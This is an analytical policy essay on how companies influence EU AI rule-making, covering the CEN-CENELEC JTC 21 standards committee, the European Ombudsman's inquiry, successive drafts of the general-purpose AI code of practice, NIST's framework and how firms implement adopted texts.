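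The questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because ETUC, the trade union body, leads the task group that ran it, and people who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to respond. The Commission gives neither the number of replies nor the exact percentages. In January 2025, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The membership may have changed since then, but the Commission says it holds no official statistics, so neither of its statements is based on a full count.

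Industry representatives also have differing interests. More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms, in fields such as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity, and most of these firms had one representative each. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei had four current employees each. A maker of medical devices may want a simple test that its two engineers can run, while a large software company may prefer a complicated one that smaller rivals can't afford.

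The national bodies cast the votes, so their committees also matter, and a few publish their membership. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands represent corporate interests (Euronews, 2025). Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These counts are more reliable than the LinkedIn search because they use official lists, but they cover only three of the 34 national members.

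### Who has the time

Committee membership is a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. If that is typical, the employers of the few people who write the standards matter more than the membership percentages cited by either side of the dispute.

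Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation, several of them anonymously. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the documents, while some colleagues had worked in standardisation for 20 years and knew its rules by heart. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting her members' views while also taking part in the meetings was a full-time job.

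Small firms face much the same problem. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a small German company may send one person to DIN, while Google sends people to standards bodies in several countries. Small firms usually cannot pay specialist consultancies to attend for them either. Shrishak added that internationally compatible standards are most useful to companies that sell in many jurisdictions, which few small firms do.

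A campaign group against corporate lobbying chose these interviewees, and many of them compete with companies for influence over the text. Their account of the costs is still credible because people with other interests agree with it. Hallensleben said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups "mobilise everything they can". The Commission told the Ombudsman that its 2025 evaluation of European standardisation found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among the main difficulties for the consumer, environmental, union and small-business organisations that the EU funds.

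ETUC (2026) put it more bluntly, telling CEN and CENELEC's committee officers in slides that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. The evidence for the first premise is therefore reasonably good for large companies, though it consists of testimony. Nobody has published a count of the hours each group spends on drafting.

### How consensus can favour companies

In a consensus process, the chair of a working group has to judge whether a proposal has broad support. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands at once and expressed very similar opinions. The expert said this looked like agreement until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen an expert defend a comment by a company colleague who sat in another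 country's delegation.

Under the rules, speakers in meetings are identified only by name and country, so a chair could easily mistake agreement among seven colleagues for agreement among seven countries. If the chair knew that all seven worked for one company, their agreement would carry about as much weight as one well-argued comment. The anecdote comes from a single unnamed source and may describe an exceptional meeting, but it shows how a company could gain influence by having many employees in a working group, even though working groups do not decide by vote.

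Companies can also supply the first text. According to Shrishak, drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company can offer its existing internal policy as a starting point. It then has little to change in its own practices when the standard comes out. The standard on data sets, for example, was still short of contributions in December 2025, and ETUC asked for more in its newsletter. A trade union could answer the same call, but it is less likely than a company to have a tested procedure for checking a data set.

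Later in the process, influence depends partly on how much time members can spend. By December 2025 the working group on risk management was completing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", in which members ask the group to look again at a point. At 15 minutes each, 400 requests would take 100 hours. An expert whose employer pays for those hours can defend every request, while a volunteer has to choose which to defend. The requests are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many came from companies.

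Companies have some influence through the positions their employees hold. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, and Microsoft and Amazon each hosted or sponsored a plenary in 2024. However, a head of delegation is not allowed to depart from the agreed national position, and providing a free venue does not change the text of a standard. Another JTC 21 expert thought the real influence lay in how delegates say things, since a delegate can abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object". That may be true, but it would be hard to test even with the minutes.

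Consensus also protects small groups that have the resources to keep participating. The few civil society experts in the working groups told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. According to ETUC, that group agreed unanimously on its quality management draft on 14 October 2025.

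The expert on both committees described a "big push" from large US companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 instead, an international standard that the Commission later refused. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Although the companies did not get the text they wanted, some interviewees suspected that delay was itself the aim. A company that dislikes a law may gain from a late standard, as the postponement of the high-risk duties showed.

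Commission officials gave a more innocent explanation at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025, saying that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays. The shortage and the year-long dispute could both have contributed, and a sincere disagreement can last as long as a tactical one. The episode therefore only partly supports the second premise. Companies with enough staff could prolong an argument but could not win it by persisting.

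### The Commission's checks

The Commission's checks limit what companies can gain in drafting, because a lenient draft is of little use to a company if the Commission refuses to cite it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission identified improvements that the cybersecurity draft needed before it could qualify for citation, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

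These interventions show that the committee does not have final say, but not that the drafts had become too lenient or that companies had caused the problems. A standard can be vague because its drafters wanted it vague or because 22 countries could not agree on anything more precise.

The Commission checks whether a standard meets the law's objectives and states its requirements clearly enough to test. It told the Ombudsman that if a standard does both, it has no power to interfere with the technical content. For example, JTC 21 might have to choose how large a difference in error rates between men and women to allow in hiring software. A draft with no limit would probably fail the check, but the Commission might have to accept either of two clear and defensible limits. Companies could still influence which one the committee picks.

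The first AI Act standard to pass all the checks was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was cited in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement. A chair from a small-business organisation and a consumer body involved from the beginning both contributed to the standard, so large firms did not settle this draft, at least, among themselves. Without the earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell which of the companies' proposals were accepted or rejected.

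Quality management may also be an easy test of the committee's balance, because it concerns a company's procedures. Hallensleben noted that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A supplier of hiring software can document every check and still sell a program that rejects too many women. The standards on bias and accuracy come closer to setting outcomes, so they are a harder test.

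### Faster drafting since October 2025

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board changed how standards are drafted and approved, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The board asked for a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. It also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the public enquiry vote is positive. The board aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

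Choosing drafters who are already active favours those who could afford to be active, probably large companies more often than consumer groups. But a small group reduces the advantage of sending many people. Seven colleagues from one company can all attend a plenary, but they can hardly all join a drafting group of eight. One determined trade union expert may have more effect in such a group than in a room of 60. The result depends on who is in the group, which the public does not know.

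Skipping the Formal Vote has a clearer drawback, because CEN and CENELEC say that they will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose an equality body outside the committee first reads the draft on bias at the enquiry and points out that it includes no comparison of how often the software shortlists women and men. If the national members approve the draft anyway, the standard can appear without the comparison. Once the Commission cites the standard, suppliers can rely on it until it is revised. A company in the working group could have raised its own concerns a year before the enquiry.

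Skipping the Formal Vote shifts influence overall from people who comment in public to people who draft in private. But companies also lose a last chance to organise a rejection, and the harm to outsiders may be smaller than the rule suggests. National members can vote against a draft that ignores a serious comment, and the calendar presented in Copenhagen still included strictly limited time for resolving comments.

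The Commission's decision to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry tends to have the same effect. The assessment should stop JTC 21 from putting an unusable draft to the public, but it also means that the committee and the Commission will have settled most of their differences before anyone else can read the text. Both then have a reason to resist large changes. US agencies face a similar incentive once they have published a proposed rule.

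### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used the EU's law on access to documents to ask the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21 and for the agendas and minutes of its working group on risk and quality management. In July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

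The complaint argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission must make sure that the process behind them is open and accountable. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. Corporate Europe Observatory modelled these changes on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover membership, conflicts of interest and transparency.

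The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. One concerned the European Commission's (2025) denial, in a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, that it was responsible for the content of CEN and CENELEC's standards or for how the two bodies write them. However, in the 2016 case *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice had described the standards bodies' work as subject to the Commission's "detailed monitoring".

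In February 2026 the Commission answered that it did have a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC had to report to it every six months, including on how well they represented different interests. The Commission maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Its answer is consistent with the earlier letter if "responsible" there means writing the text, but the Commission now emphasised its supervision of the process rather than its distance from it.

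The reply also set out the secrecy rules. CEN and CENELEC's regulations keep working documents within the organisations taking part in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings agree not to reveal others' identity or affiliation, unless they have consent or the information is in the official minutes. Even on the internal platform, members can see only which national body appointed an expert. At least five Commission officials can log in to JTC 21's folders there, but the Commission treats the documents as belonging to CEN and CENELEC and argues that releasing preparatory papers would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

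The Commission's best argument concerned conflicts of interest. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have none. Applied to JTC 21, that rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, along with its engineers' knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a committee can let a Microsoft engineer take part and publicly disclose who employs them.

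The Commission's only comment on disclosure itself was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies' national members sell standards, so free drafts could cost them money. But a list of committee members would not replace a standard, and the British, French and Dutch bodies already publish information about who sits on their AI committees.

In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its supervision but wrote that important issues remained. The Court's ruling on access to finished standards had not settled whether the same public interest covers minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

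In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law, and suggested how the Commission could encourage more transparency.

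The Ombudsman rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the Commission had broken its duties. But the inquiry did not decide whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies and could examine only the Commission's conduct. The Commission could have supervised the committee properly even if companies had far more experts on it.

### Remedies for the drafting stage

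Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write some of the rules itself, by adopting "common specifications" in place of missing or inadequate standards. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Officials whose documents fall under EU access law would then write the text. They would still need companies' knowledge, and a dozen reviewers would struggle to replace 200 experts. Companies would also redirect their lobbying to the Commission, whose senior members already held most of their registered meetings on AI with industry in 2023.

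A division of labour looks more promising than a complete transfer. The Commission could decide questions of rights, such as how large a difference between groups of applicants is acceptable, while JTC 21 worked out how to measure it. Giorgi takes a similar view in principle, seeing some advantage in leaving technical details to standards but not in letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights. However, technical questions are often hard to separate from questions of rights. For example, whether to count rejected applications or rejected applicants sounds technical but may determine whether a program passes.

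Civil society organisations already receive public money. On average, the Commission gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC for consumers, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment and €366,000 to ETUC for workers, and Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. These sums cover all subjects, from toys to lifts. The Commission's evaluation found that they offset most of the organisations' costs, but that finding covers only the costs they actually incur, not the cost of additional experts they cannot afford to send.

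More funding would help groups such as ETUC attend meetings but would not give them a vote. ETUC's slides describe its right to give an opinion as "nice to have", with "limited teeth". To influence the votes, it would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies. Splitting its whole annual grant among them would provide less than €11,000 per country and leave nothing for other work. Funding national consumer groups and unions to join mirror committees might therefore achieve more than another seat in JTC 21. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, calls for adequate funding, simpler access and clearer governance of technical committees.

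Requiring participants to disclose their affiliations would be easier than either. A chair could then see that seven supporters share an employer, and researchers could replace the two disputed counts with a proper one. Disclosure would help less against a company that sends one excellent engineer with a ready-made draft. It also wouldn't reveal whom a consultant represents unless consultants had to name their clients.

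The Commission could make such duties binding through its proposed replacement for Regulation 1025/2012, which Adach welcomed in October 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal. CEN and CENELEC planned to finish the AI Act's first standards before the end of 2026, so new rules on openness will probably come too late for those drafts. The rules could still apply to the revisions, in which JTC 21 is supposed to address any comments it postponed.

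## Drafting in public: what consultation records show

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI left a much better record than JTC 21's standards. Its drafters published three drafts before the final text and added notes to two of them explaining why they had changed particular clauses. Outsiders can therefore check whether companies' objections altered the text.

### How to compare drafts

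The method has four steps:

1. Line up the successive versions and list each change in what companies have to do.
2. Find out who had asked for the change before the drafters made it.
3. Look for other explanations, such as legal limits, other commenters or the drafters' own second thoughts.
4. Check whether the change survived into the final text.

The last step matters because the final text may undo a company's early gains. Suppose a company persuades the drafters to cut the retention period for incident records from three years to one. If the final text goes back to three years, the company influenced a draft but not the outcome.

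Submissions are an imperfect guide to who wanted what. *AI Regulation in the European Union: Examining Non-State Actor Preferences* (2023) describes research on an earlier consultation about the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. That consultation drew 1,216 contributions, but the researchers had to exclude 460 that lacked information on who had sent them. They also could not tell how well the rest represented everyone with a stake in AI, because nobody knows the full population.

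### How the chairs drafted the code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission's AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome, and gave them organisational support and legal advice. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment.

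The chairs published the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November 2024. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025. The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

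| Version | Written responses the chairs had received since the previous step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 draft | 427, to an opening consultation |
| December 2024 draft | 354, on the November draft |
| March 2025 draft | 336, on the December draft |
| July 2025 final text | Comments on the March draft, due by 30 March |

Surveys asked participants to rate each measure in the draft, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). Participants could also attend working group meetings. The companies that develop general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls providers, had additional workshops with the chairs. In January 2025, for example, the working groups met in the week of the 13th and the provider workshops were planned for the week after, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice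 published* (2024).

The chairs had only three weeks between the November survey and the December draft, and they warned that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A researcher who counts every unchanged clause in that draft as a rejected request will therefore underestimate the commenters' influence.

### Independent assessment of the riskiest models

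The code's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The AI Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models' capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU, for instance on public safety or fundamental rights. One of the most contested questions was whether providers must let outsiders assess these models before release.

| Version | What the provider has to do before release | Exceptions |
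|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" | None listed, but the general commitment applied "as appropriate" |
| December 2024 | Have qualified outsiders carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment | The provider can show that the model adds no risk beyond those already on the EU market and has the expertise to assess the risk itself; or it can find no qualified assessor |
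| March 2025 | Have independent outsiders assess all identified systemic risks, from 2 November 2025 | The model is derived from a safe model, or is at least as safe as another that meets listed conditions; or the provider can find no qualified assessor |
| July 2025 | Have qualified independent outsiders assess the model | The model is already proven comparably safe; or the provider cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts |

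The July row follows the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

According to the chairs' note in the December draft, providers said that qualified assessors were still scarce, that the duty could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it might turn into a system of prior approval. Some respondents wanted compliance to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than in November. The chairs kept the duty but added exceptions and made clear that providers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

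These exceptions look like a response to providers, and the chairs said they added them to address the concerns they had heard. But the chairs had already asked in November when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", so they might have added exceptions anyway. The law may also explain the exceptions. For their revision, the chairs cited a recital of the AI Act that refers to "internal or independent external testing". This wording makes an unconditional duty to use outside assessors hard to defend.

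The March draft loosened some requirements for external assessment and tightened others. It gave providers a grace period until November 2025, which the chairs attributed to a shortage of evaluators, and let them refuse an evaluator who would not protect their trade secrets. However, the duty now covered all the systemic risks a provider had identified instead of a subset, and providers had to advertise for assessors for at least two weeks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft diluted the code overall but made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment.

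Neither side was satisfied. Industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The think tank interface (2025) argued that strict third-party assessments were vital to protect citizens and give customers confidence in European AI. The final text kept the assessment duty, despite opposition from companies that wanted it to be voluntary.

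The rules for testing models after release show how a company can get wording changed and still receive new duties. The December draft required providers to give outside researchers "non-restrictive access" to their released models. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to this phrase and proposed alternatives such as rewards for people who report flaws. The March draft dropped the phrase and let providers set criteria for access, but it also required them to give researchers free credits and access to versions of their models without certain safeguards.

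The final text gives companies two exceptions on external assessment that the November draft did not, but it is still stricter than having no duty at all. It requires outside assessment of any model that is riskier than those already available, if a qualified evaluator can be found. The access requirements are also demanding, and can include access to a model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

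### Which risks companies must assess

The list of systemic risks changed in a direction that companies probably welcomed, but the evidence that they caused the change is weaker.

| Version | Risks that every provider of these models must assess | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the list |
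| December 2024 | Five: automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight" | On the list, limited to illegal discrimination |
| March 2025 | Four: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Among other risks "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | The same four | Among the types of risk that the provider must use to compile its own list |

The chairs explained in March that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered the removed risks serious, but "better addressed" by other laws and other parts of the AI Act. This argument is reasonable for hiring, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an employer uses it to rank applicants, while the supplier of the hiring software does, and has its own duties under the Act.

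The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed, arguing in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws do not address the risks to fundamental rights that come from the models themselves. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If bias grows with scale in this way, it may be specific to advanced models after all. The December draft had made the related point that a biased model can pass on its discriminatory patterns to many products built on it.

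Legal limits cannot fully explain the change, because the Act's definition of systemic risk was the same in November as in March. The chairs may have applied the definition more carefully, since in November they had asked for criteria for deciding which risks are systemic. Alternatively, companies may have drawn their attention to it.

The industry submission from the German register only partly supports the second possibility. It did not mention discrimination, but it asked the chairs to restrict the code to what developers can do to the model itself and leave the rest to the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The chairs gave a similar explanation in March. The arguments match, but the submission did not request the specific change the chairs made, and a lawyer with no connection to the industry could have made the same argument.

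The July text partly reversed the March change. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it names the same four risks for particular attention, but its wider categories include public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires providers to use these categories to list possible risks, analyse them and identify which are systemic. A provider can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it has to go through this process first, which is more than the words "potential consideration" suggested.

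### A requirement that disappeared and came back

The clearest match between a company request and a change concerns a smaller provision, on how often each provider should check whether it is following the safety framework it has to write.

In November the draft required an annual assessment of whether the framework was adequate and whether the company adhered to it. In December the chairs changed this to every six months. The industry submission called such reports redundant and asked for updates only when a model's risks had changed significantly. In March the chairs wrote that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had complained about paperwork, and that the adherence assessment had caused particularly strong concern. They removed the adherence assessment and required an adequacy assessment after a significant change or once a year, whichever came first.

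The record here shows an objection, an explanation from the drafters and a change consistent with both. This is about the best evidence of influence on a draft possible without access to the drafters' private discussions.

The final text restored the adherence assessment. Companies must report any failures to follow their framework, explain why they happened, and plan remedies if they might fail again. They must do this every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer working. This is close to the November draft in frequency and coverage. Comparing only December with March would therefore suggest that providers had won, even though little changed between November and July.

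Other changes also loosened some requirements and tightened others. The December draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. The March draft required this only where necessary to assess or reduce risks, although the chairs noted that publication was already common in the industry. The March draft also extended the time for which companies must keep records of serious incidents from 12 to 36 months, because respondents had found 12 too short.

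Companies also differed in what they objected to. Hugging Face hosts freely downloadable models. Its response, *EU AI Act*, welcomed much of the March draft's section on systemic risk, including the greater openness about decisions to release a model. Counting "industry" requests together would hide such differences.

### The dispute over privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving technology companies privileged access. Their report, which Corporate Europe Observatory published as *Coded for Privileged Access*, was based on interviews and lobby papers. According to Euronews, it said the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. The separate provider workshops were central to the complaint. The report also quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the December draft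 "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU.

The Commission held the workshops because the code is addressed mainly to providers, who have to carry out its duties. The AI Act also gives providers a special position, since it lets the AI Office invite them and national authorities to help draw up codes, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

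This justifies hearing from providers in detail, but not from them alone. People who would suffer from a badly tested model also have an interest in the details, and they could have challenged a claim that some test was impossible. When the chairs published the March draft, the European Commission planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, according to its *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but the chairs had already made the changes in that draft.

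The campaign groups are right that providers had more access and that the chairs changed clauses in response to their concerns, but the drafts do not show that the extra access caused those changes. The same companies also filled in the surveys, and the chairs' notes do not separate survey responses from workshop comments. A change that providers had requested only in the workshops would be evidence that access itself mattered, but outsiders cannot look for one without minutes.

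The groups later complained to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They said the Commission had not responded to this criticism (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). Consultants who organise meetings and summarise comments could affect a text without writing any of it. For example, they could leave an objection out of a summary, and comparing drafts would not reveal the omission.

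In June, before the final text was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access late in the process. This stage is the hardest to check because the chairs published no further draft between March and July, and the final text has no notes explaining what they changed. The US government had also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code, so a change that suited American companies might have come from diplomatic pressure.

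The companies did not get everything they wanted in those months, since the adherence assessment came back and external assessment stayed compulsory, but they may have prevented something stricter. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs said they had weighed feedback from several groups, made difficult trade-offs and worked within legal constraints. That is probably true, but it does not explain any particular clause.

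### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The US standards agency NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework through a series of public documents. It requested information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and drafts in March and August 2022, and released the final text in January 2023. NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

Nobody appears to have published a study that systematically matches these comments to the changes between drafts. Tran and colleagues' study of US consultations on AI did not trace what agencies did with the comments. Following a single change shows how much work such matching would take.

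The March 2022 draft divided the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics (such as accuracy), socio-technical characteristics (such as privacy) and "guiding principles" (such as fairness). In August NIST replaced the three groups with a single list of characteristics that included fairness. The final text keeps fairness on the list and asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

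The change looks like a success for civil rights groups, because a supplier of hiring software can endorse a guiding principle without testing anything. But the practical difference may be small, since the March draft had already listed "managing bias" as a characteristic. Companies also had a reason to want one simple list. NIST's staff could have reached the same view on their own, as the agency had published a separate report on bias in AI that March.

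Unlike the code's chairs, NIST did not add notes to its drafts. A researcher would have to read all the comments on the March draft to find out who had asked for the change. If both companies and civil rights groups had asked for it, the researcher could not tell from the comments alone whether either group was decisive.

A summary of comments is even less useful for tracing company influence if it leaves out names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group advising the state, received more than 60 responses to its draft, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The report describes the feedback and explains how the group used it, but for privacy reasons does not reveal who requested what. Readers can therefore see that the group responded to criticism, but can't tell whether it acted on requests from companies.

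### How much influence the records can prove

The record of the EU code supports the limited claim that providers' objections changed several clauses between drafts, especially the exceptions to external assessment and the checks on safety frameworks. Some of those gains did not last. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) goes further and concludes that industry participation shaped the code to a significant extent. The chairs' notes are consistent with that conclusion but provide no way to measure the extent. Oueslati had also co-written the article accusing the Commission of granting privileged access, so the two publications are not fully independent.

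Comparing the drafts may also understate companies' influence, because the comparison starts with the November draft. By the time the chairs wrote it, they had read more than 400 submissions and held a workshop with providers.

The chairs' notes may exaggerate the influence of comments. Drafters who want participants to feel heard have a reason to present a change as a response to feedback, even if they had already planned it. The chairs acknowledged that providers had asked for changes, which makes the notes more credible, but they were still explaining their own decisions.

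These records make comparisons between open and closed drafting misleading. Suppose companies cause ten changes to the code and ten to a JTC 21 standard. The chairs' notes reveal six of the changes to the code, and an expert who worked on the standard discloses one of the changes to it. Anyone who counts documented cases will conclude that companies had six times as much influence on the code as on the standard, even though their influence was equal.

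Openness may reduce companies' influence as well as making it more visible. Because the March draft was public, civil society groups could see that the chairs had moved discrimination to a weaker list, and they objected. The final text then strengthened the duty to consider such risks. There is no proof that the objections caused this, but in a closed committee the groups might not have known about the move until the standard was nearly finished.

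## Implementation: how companies apply the adopted text

When the chairs of the EU code finished their work in July 2025, each developer still had to decide whether to sign, whom to accept as a "qualified" evaluator and how much risk to tolerate. The case that company input matters most at this stage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adopted texts leave companies discretion, meaning a choice between several ways of complying.
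2. Companies use this discretion first, often long before an authority checks.
3. Outsiders see little of the result, so they can rarely correct it.
4. Company input therefore matters most in implementation.

A standard for hiring software has no effect until suppliers act on it, so in a trivial sense suppliers always decide everything. It is more useful to compare a company's reading of the text with the reading that someone else, such as a regulator, could have imposed.

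### Is vague drafting to blame?

Companies can choose how to interpret a text only because its drafters left it open to more than one reading. If companies lobbied for the text to require only an "appropriate" error rate, they secured during drafting the flexibility they later use in implementation. On this view, most of what looks like influence on implementation is the result of influence on drafting.

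That is right if companies kept out a precise text that was available. It is less convincing if the committee could not agree, or if nobody knew the right number. In 2025, for example, no drafter could have calculated how often users could get around the safeguards of a model released in 2027 before it became dangerous.

One way to check whether a company's reading of the adopted text mattered is to ask whether the company would act differently under another reading that the text also permits. Suppose a standard requires a supplier to test its hiring program on a "representative sample" and to keep the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates below five percentage points. The supplier has two customers, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants.

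| Sample the supplier tests | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer only | 30% | 18% | 12 points | Fails |
| Second customer only | 25% | 24% | 1 point | Passes |
| Both customers | 27.5% | 21% | 6.5 points | Fails |

A supplier that tests only the second customer's applicants can leave the program unchanged. The drafters could have prevented this by defining the sample, so the objection is partly right. But the supplier needed both the loose wording and a convenient interpretation of it. Under the earlier invented standard, companies could defeat some requirements at either of two stages, so keeping them out of one stage would not have helped. Here, keeping them out of either stage is enough, and a regulator could tell suppliers to test all their customers' applicants without revising the standard.

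### Choosing whether to sign

Euronews reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. An early European Commission list had 28 names, while the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 by September 2026. Eight lesser-known firms were no longer listed and one had joined, but no major developer had left. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or found that the code did not apply to them.

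Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, while Meta has to do this for all of its own duties under the Act.

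Companies that refuse to sign the EU code of practice miss out on the reduced paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission promises signatories. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

If Kaplan is right that the code requires more than the Act, Meta's refusal lets it skip the extra measures. If he is wrong, Meta has to do something equivalent anyway, and the refusal mainly changes how it proves compliance. Only an authority or a court can settle this, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models during the first year of their duties. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, each company worked largely from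 its own reading of the rules, which is consistent with the argument for implementation.

### Interpreting the code

Signatories can also influence how officials interpret the code. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help apply it consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, signatories and officials discussed how to carry out specific measures on safety and copyright, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such meetings can show that a measure does not work in practice. They also let companies argue for a lenient interpretation after public comments have closed, and comparing drafts of the code would not reveal this influence.

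Signatories also have a say in later versions of the code. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years. The European Commission says it will share any update with the signatories for their consideration and invite them to sign again, and a company that dislikes the new text can decline.

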